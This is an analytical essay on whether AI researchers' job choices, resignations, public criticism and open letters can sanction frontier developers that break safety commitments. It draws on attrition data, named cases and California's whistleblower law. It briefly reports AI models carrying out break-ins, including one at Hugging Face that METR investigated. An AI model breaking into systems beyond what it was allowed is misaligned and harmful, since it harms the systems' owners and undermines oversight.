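A developer that has stopped promising to pause still needs people who can build its next model. Few people have experience building such models, and most of them could soon find work at a competitor. A comic who refuses to share a bill with a joke thief has power only if losing him would hurt the club, and losing some of their researchers would certainly hurt frontier developers.

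Researchers who object to a developer's conduct can turn down its job offers, resign, criticise it after resigning, or take better habits to their next employer. None of this requires rival companies to agree with each other, so it avoids most problems with competition law.

### Who moves, and why

The best recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), 60 percent of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August went straight to three competitors: 25 percent to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

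In an older report, which Fortune (2025) summarised, the venture capital firm SignalFire measured how many employees hired in the previous two years had stayed.

| Company | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Recent hires who stayed (SignalFire, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 67% |
| Meta | 3 in 2025 | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 78% |

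Zeki's ratios of hires to departures make fast-growing companies look better at keeping staff. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 percent a year since 2022, so a team of 100 would become 252 after a year. At 22 hires per departure, the team gains 21 people for each one who leaves, so a gain of 152 implies only about 7 departures. The same calculation for OpenAI, which grew by 97 percent a year, gives about 21 departures per 100 staff. These estimates are rough because they assume that 2025 was an average year. For comparison, SignalFire (2026) puts yearly attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9 percent.

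Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan reasons that included cash-heavy offers, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the attraction of owning shares in a company about to go public, but not safety. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) adds access to computing power, influence over what a company builds, and "ideological differences", which could include safety.

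Nobody seems to have counted departures by reason, so the share due to safety is unknown. Public resignations over safety must be a small share of the total. If a tenth of the people Zeki tracks left in a year, about 2,090 people would leave, and 20 public resignations over safety would be about 1 percent of those departures. More people may leave with the same worries without saying so publicly, but their employers can easily say they left for money.

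Even a resignation on principle may have little to do with safety norms. In February 2026, an OpenAI researcher resigned with "deep reservations" about the company's advertising plans, according to CNN (2026). *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (Axios, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher left the same week, partly to write poetry. xAI lost two co-founders and at least six other researchers within a few weeks. One of the founders, Jimmy Ba, had led research and safety there, but *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that his farewell post thanked Elon Musk rather than rebuking him.

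### Turning down a job

Refusing to join is the easiest of these sanctions to impose. A candidate with several offers loses little by choosing the more careful company, and doesn't have to wait for anyone else to act.

Anthropic is the obvious test case because it has long presented itself as the careful developer. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match the enormous offers Meta made to rivals' staff in 2025 and said his employees were staying anyway.

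But Anthropic was also growing quickly and giving staff shares that were likely to rise in value. A source told Axios that Amodei has worried about some newcomers joining for the money rather than the mission. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and recruits did not obviously punish it. It was still the most popular destination for people leaving DeepMind, and in June it hired John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins. About half of the twelve months in Zeki's data came before the change, so the data might not show a small effect, but would probably show a large one.

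### What a resignation costs the developer

In the earlier example with invented figures, a developer gained a month on its rivals by cutting a test short. Others had a 40 percent chance of both noticing and punishing it, and a loss next year counted for 90 percent of the same loss today. If resignations were the only punishment, they would have to set the developer back by nearly three months to outweigh that gain (1 / (0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 2.8).

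A whole team might manage that, but one person in a staff of thousands almost certainly couldn't. A steady loss of good people does hurt employers, because research depends on trust and unwritten knowledge. Of the 29 authors named on the paper that introduced AlphaFold2, the system behind Jumper's prize, 13 have left DeepMind. Yet DeepMind was still hiring about two people for every one it lost.

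The people most likely to resign over safety are often people whose departure does little harm to a developer's business. A reckless company that loses its safety researchers also loses the staff who might have slowed it down. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, said resignations had decimated its researchers working on the safety of future, more general AI. OpenAI kept training and releasing models. Engineers who make models more capable could do more damage by leaving, but most of them would do the same work for a rival. This may still be an improvement if the rival is more careful.

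Researchers may also lose leverage over their employers as AI systems take on more AI research. According to Axios, some already think the period in which their expertise commands a premium is ending. In terms of the six conditions, developers are becoming less dependent on their punishers.

### What it costs the researcher

Leaving is easier in California than in most places because state law has voided nearly all non-compete agreements since 1872. These agreements bar employees from working for a competitor for some time after they leave. Since 2024, the law has applied regardless of where the employee signed. An engineer at OpenAI in San Francisco can resign and start at Anthropic within days, so she loses little income if she leaves over an objection, and OpenAI loses her to a competitor.

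The same rule helps the developer she left, which can hire her replacement from a competitor just as quickly.

English courts will enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs, which matters for DeepMind because its headquarters are in London. Fortune listed "strict noncompetes" alongside very high pay as ways companies were keeping researchers. A long notice period can have a similar effect, because the employer may put someone on garden leave, paying them for months while giving them no work and no access. Models improve every few months, so much of what that person knows will be out of date before a rival can use it.

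Unvested equity, which is stock that employees keep only if they stay for a set time, discourages researchers from leaving even in California. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If she resigns after one year, she gives up $3 million. A competitor that badly wants her may replace some of that, but a university or a charity can't. Moving to another company in the race is therefore cheaper for her than leaving the race.

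Jacob Coxon forfeited all his equity when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months at the company. He explained in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that the first of it would have vested two months later. Reports at the time suggested that Anthropic might go public at close to $2 trillion.

### Carrying norms to the next employer

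When researchers change jobs, they bring expectations about how a company should test a model and who may stop a release. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team until May 2024, then led similar work at Anthropic. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but felt they must get there first.

Axios describes the frontier developers as a "single, tightly connected ecosystem" that hires from the same small pool. Someone with friends at three companies may hear long before any journalist that one of the companies rushed a test. This resembles Bernstein's picture of the Maghribi traders, in which most news travelled through a few ties between clusters.

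Confidentiality limits what departing researchers can pass on. Trade secret law still applies in California, and Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple employees, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to draw secrets out of job candidates. A researcher who tells a new employer about a safety failure at the old one may also reveal how the old employer's model works. Because that could give the old employer grounds to sue, the researcher has a reason to say nothing.

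Recruits can also weaken a company's safety norms. If most of them come from companies that treat outside testing as optional, they may bring that attitude with them.

### The people who stay

Resignations change who is left to object. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers would protest loudly if it skipped a safety test. The company skips one, and ten of those 20 resign. It replaces them with ten people who knew about the breach and took the job anyway, and perhaps one of them would protest next time. The company now has 11 objectors instead of 20, which makes the next breach easier. High pay tends to have the same effect, because it attracts people who mind breaches less and gives everyone else a reason to tolerate more of them.

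Objectors sometimes do more by staying. When Coxon resigned, two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed parts of what he had said and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Samuel Marks, who had criticised xAI the year before, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Anthropic can dismiss criticism from Coxon, who had worked there for four months, more easily than criticism from the head of its own alignment research.

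Rivals can also hire someone whom a former employer blames. In January 2026 OpenAI hired Barret Zoph from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Fortune (2026) reported that sources had claimed the start-up fired him for "unethical reasons", and that OpenAI answered, "We do not share these concerns." The claim may have been wrong or unfair, and it had no evident connection to AI safety. But OpenAI made its own judgment within days, and the former employer's opinion didn't keep Zoph out of work. At least one competitor would probably also hire an executive who had overruled a safety team.

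### Speaking out after leaving

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of anyone who refused. Employees have already earned their vested shares, so this was a far greater threat than the usual loss of unvested ones. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. When the terms became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual.

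These terms made breaches harder to detect, because former employees are often the only people able and willing to describe one. Kokotajlo did not sign and later criticized OpenAI publicly, which the terms might have prevented.

Coxon's resignation post got more than 115 million views within days. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which makes him more believable than an executive who warns about AI while selling it. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised both companies. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors. His complaint was about the race and the corners companies would eventually have to cut, so he did not accuse Anthropic in the post of breaking any particular norm.

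The post's effect is hard to judge. Five days later the heads of the biggest developers backed slower development, but the summer's break-ins by AI models had already alarmed them, and Amodei's essay was the immediate cause. Coxon urged other researchers to call for different conditions. Anthropic still went public that autumn.

### The October 2026 dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Both sides agree that the dismissals followed an investigation, but they disagree about almost everything else.

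OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what the information was.

The researchers replied in a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak wrote separately that the only reason he had heard for his firing was how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him more detail. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI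 fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more eagerly when the disclosure is embarrassing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) says the underlying dispute is over how staff may work with outside evaluators. Outsiders can't determine how true each account is unless OpenAI publishes its findings.

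The dismissals could weaken enforcement whoever is right. METR's reviews are the field's closest equivalent to an inspection, and METR learns a good deal from the employees it talks to. Employees who don't know what they may tell METR will now say much less than they're allowed to. The three researchers warned in their letter that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals had already made colleagues more reluctant to disagree openly. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing exactly what staff may tell an evaluator.

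It was also the second disputed firing that year. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed letting ChatGPT produce pornographic content. CNN reported that OpenAI had accused her of discriminating against a male employee, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company said her dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

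### What the law protects

California's Senate Bill 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting danger, or making them sign contracts that prevent such reports. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger connected with a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports and send monthly updates to the person who used it on what they are doing about the problem.

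The protection applies to reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. METR, newspapers and rivals' safety teams are not among these recipients. A Californian researcher who warned METR about a flaw in a company's monitoring would have little protection under this part of the law, and someone who wrote a post like Coxon's would have even less. An engineer who trains models and merely notices something alarming may not count as a covered employee.

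New York removed the whistleblower protections from its own law before passing it. Unlike California's law, the European Union's general whistleblower directive can protect people who go public after the authorities have failed to act, or when the danger is imminent. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Like the incident reports that developers must file, these protections mostly help information reach officials, not peers or customers.

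### Does a signature cost anything?

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI research, is the largest joint statement by frontier developers' staff so far. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,300 by September.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, reports that Andrew Trask divided the number of early signatures from each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn. He got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google and DeepMind together. The employee counts include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher.

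Signing the letter was safe at the companies where most people signed. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, so an OpenAI employee who signed was agreeing with management. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was the one conspicuous absence, and it may also have been the company where signing would have taken the most courage.

The letter's signatories also punished nobody. They named no violator, made no demands of their employers and did not threaten to resign. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz thought this was the right tradeoff because stronger wording would have lost signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, replied that the letter was still "softpedaling" and that a phrase like "emerging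 risks" could mean almost anything.

The letter did show employees at each company that many people at the others shared their worries, which can matter when everyone is waiting for someone else to go first. The next day Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter may have made it easier for the executives to voice their proposals in September. But it was a request for a new rule and did nothing to enforce existing ones.

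OpenAI employees signed a much stronger letter in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors brought him back and resigned. He returned within five days. The threat was specific and nearly unanimous, and Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they could afford to carry it out. Many also had shares whose value depended on the outcome. Researchers can force a developer to change course, but in this case they were protecting their chief executive and their own wealth. A similar threat over a skipped safety test would require many of them to act against their financial interest.

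Researchers could make such a threat less risky for themselves by making it conditional. Suppose 500 engineers each promised to stop work on any model released in breach of the company's own framework, with the promise taking effect only once all 500 had signed. No engineer would be bound before the others, and the company would know in advance what it would lose by a breach, which it can't learn from a letter addressed to Washington.

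### Doubts in private

By November, many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

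Making an anonymous remark to a journalist is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, but it is riskier than signing a letter the chief executive has signed, since the source may lose their job if the company finds out. The remark also carries less weight, because readers can't tell who is speaking or how many colleagues disagree.

Neither company announced a change in response. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. Both seem to have been describing earlier decisions.

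One idea under discussion was to stop releasing the most powerful models and use them only inside the company. Anthropic's spokesperson objected, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal-only use would also leave customers and most outside testers with nothing to examine, so almost everyone able to notice a breach would work for the developer.
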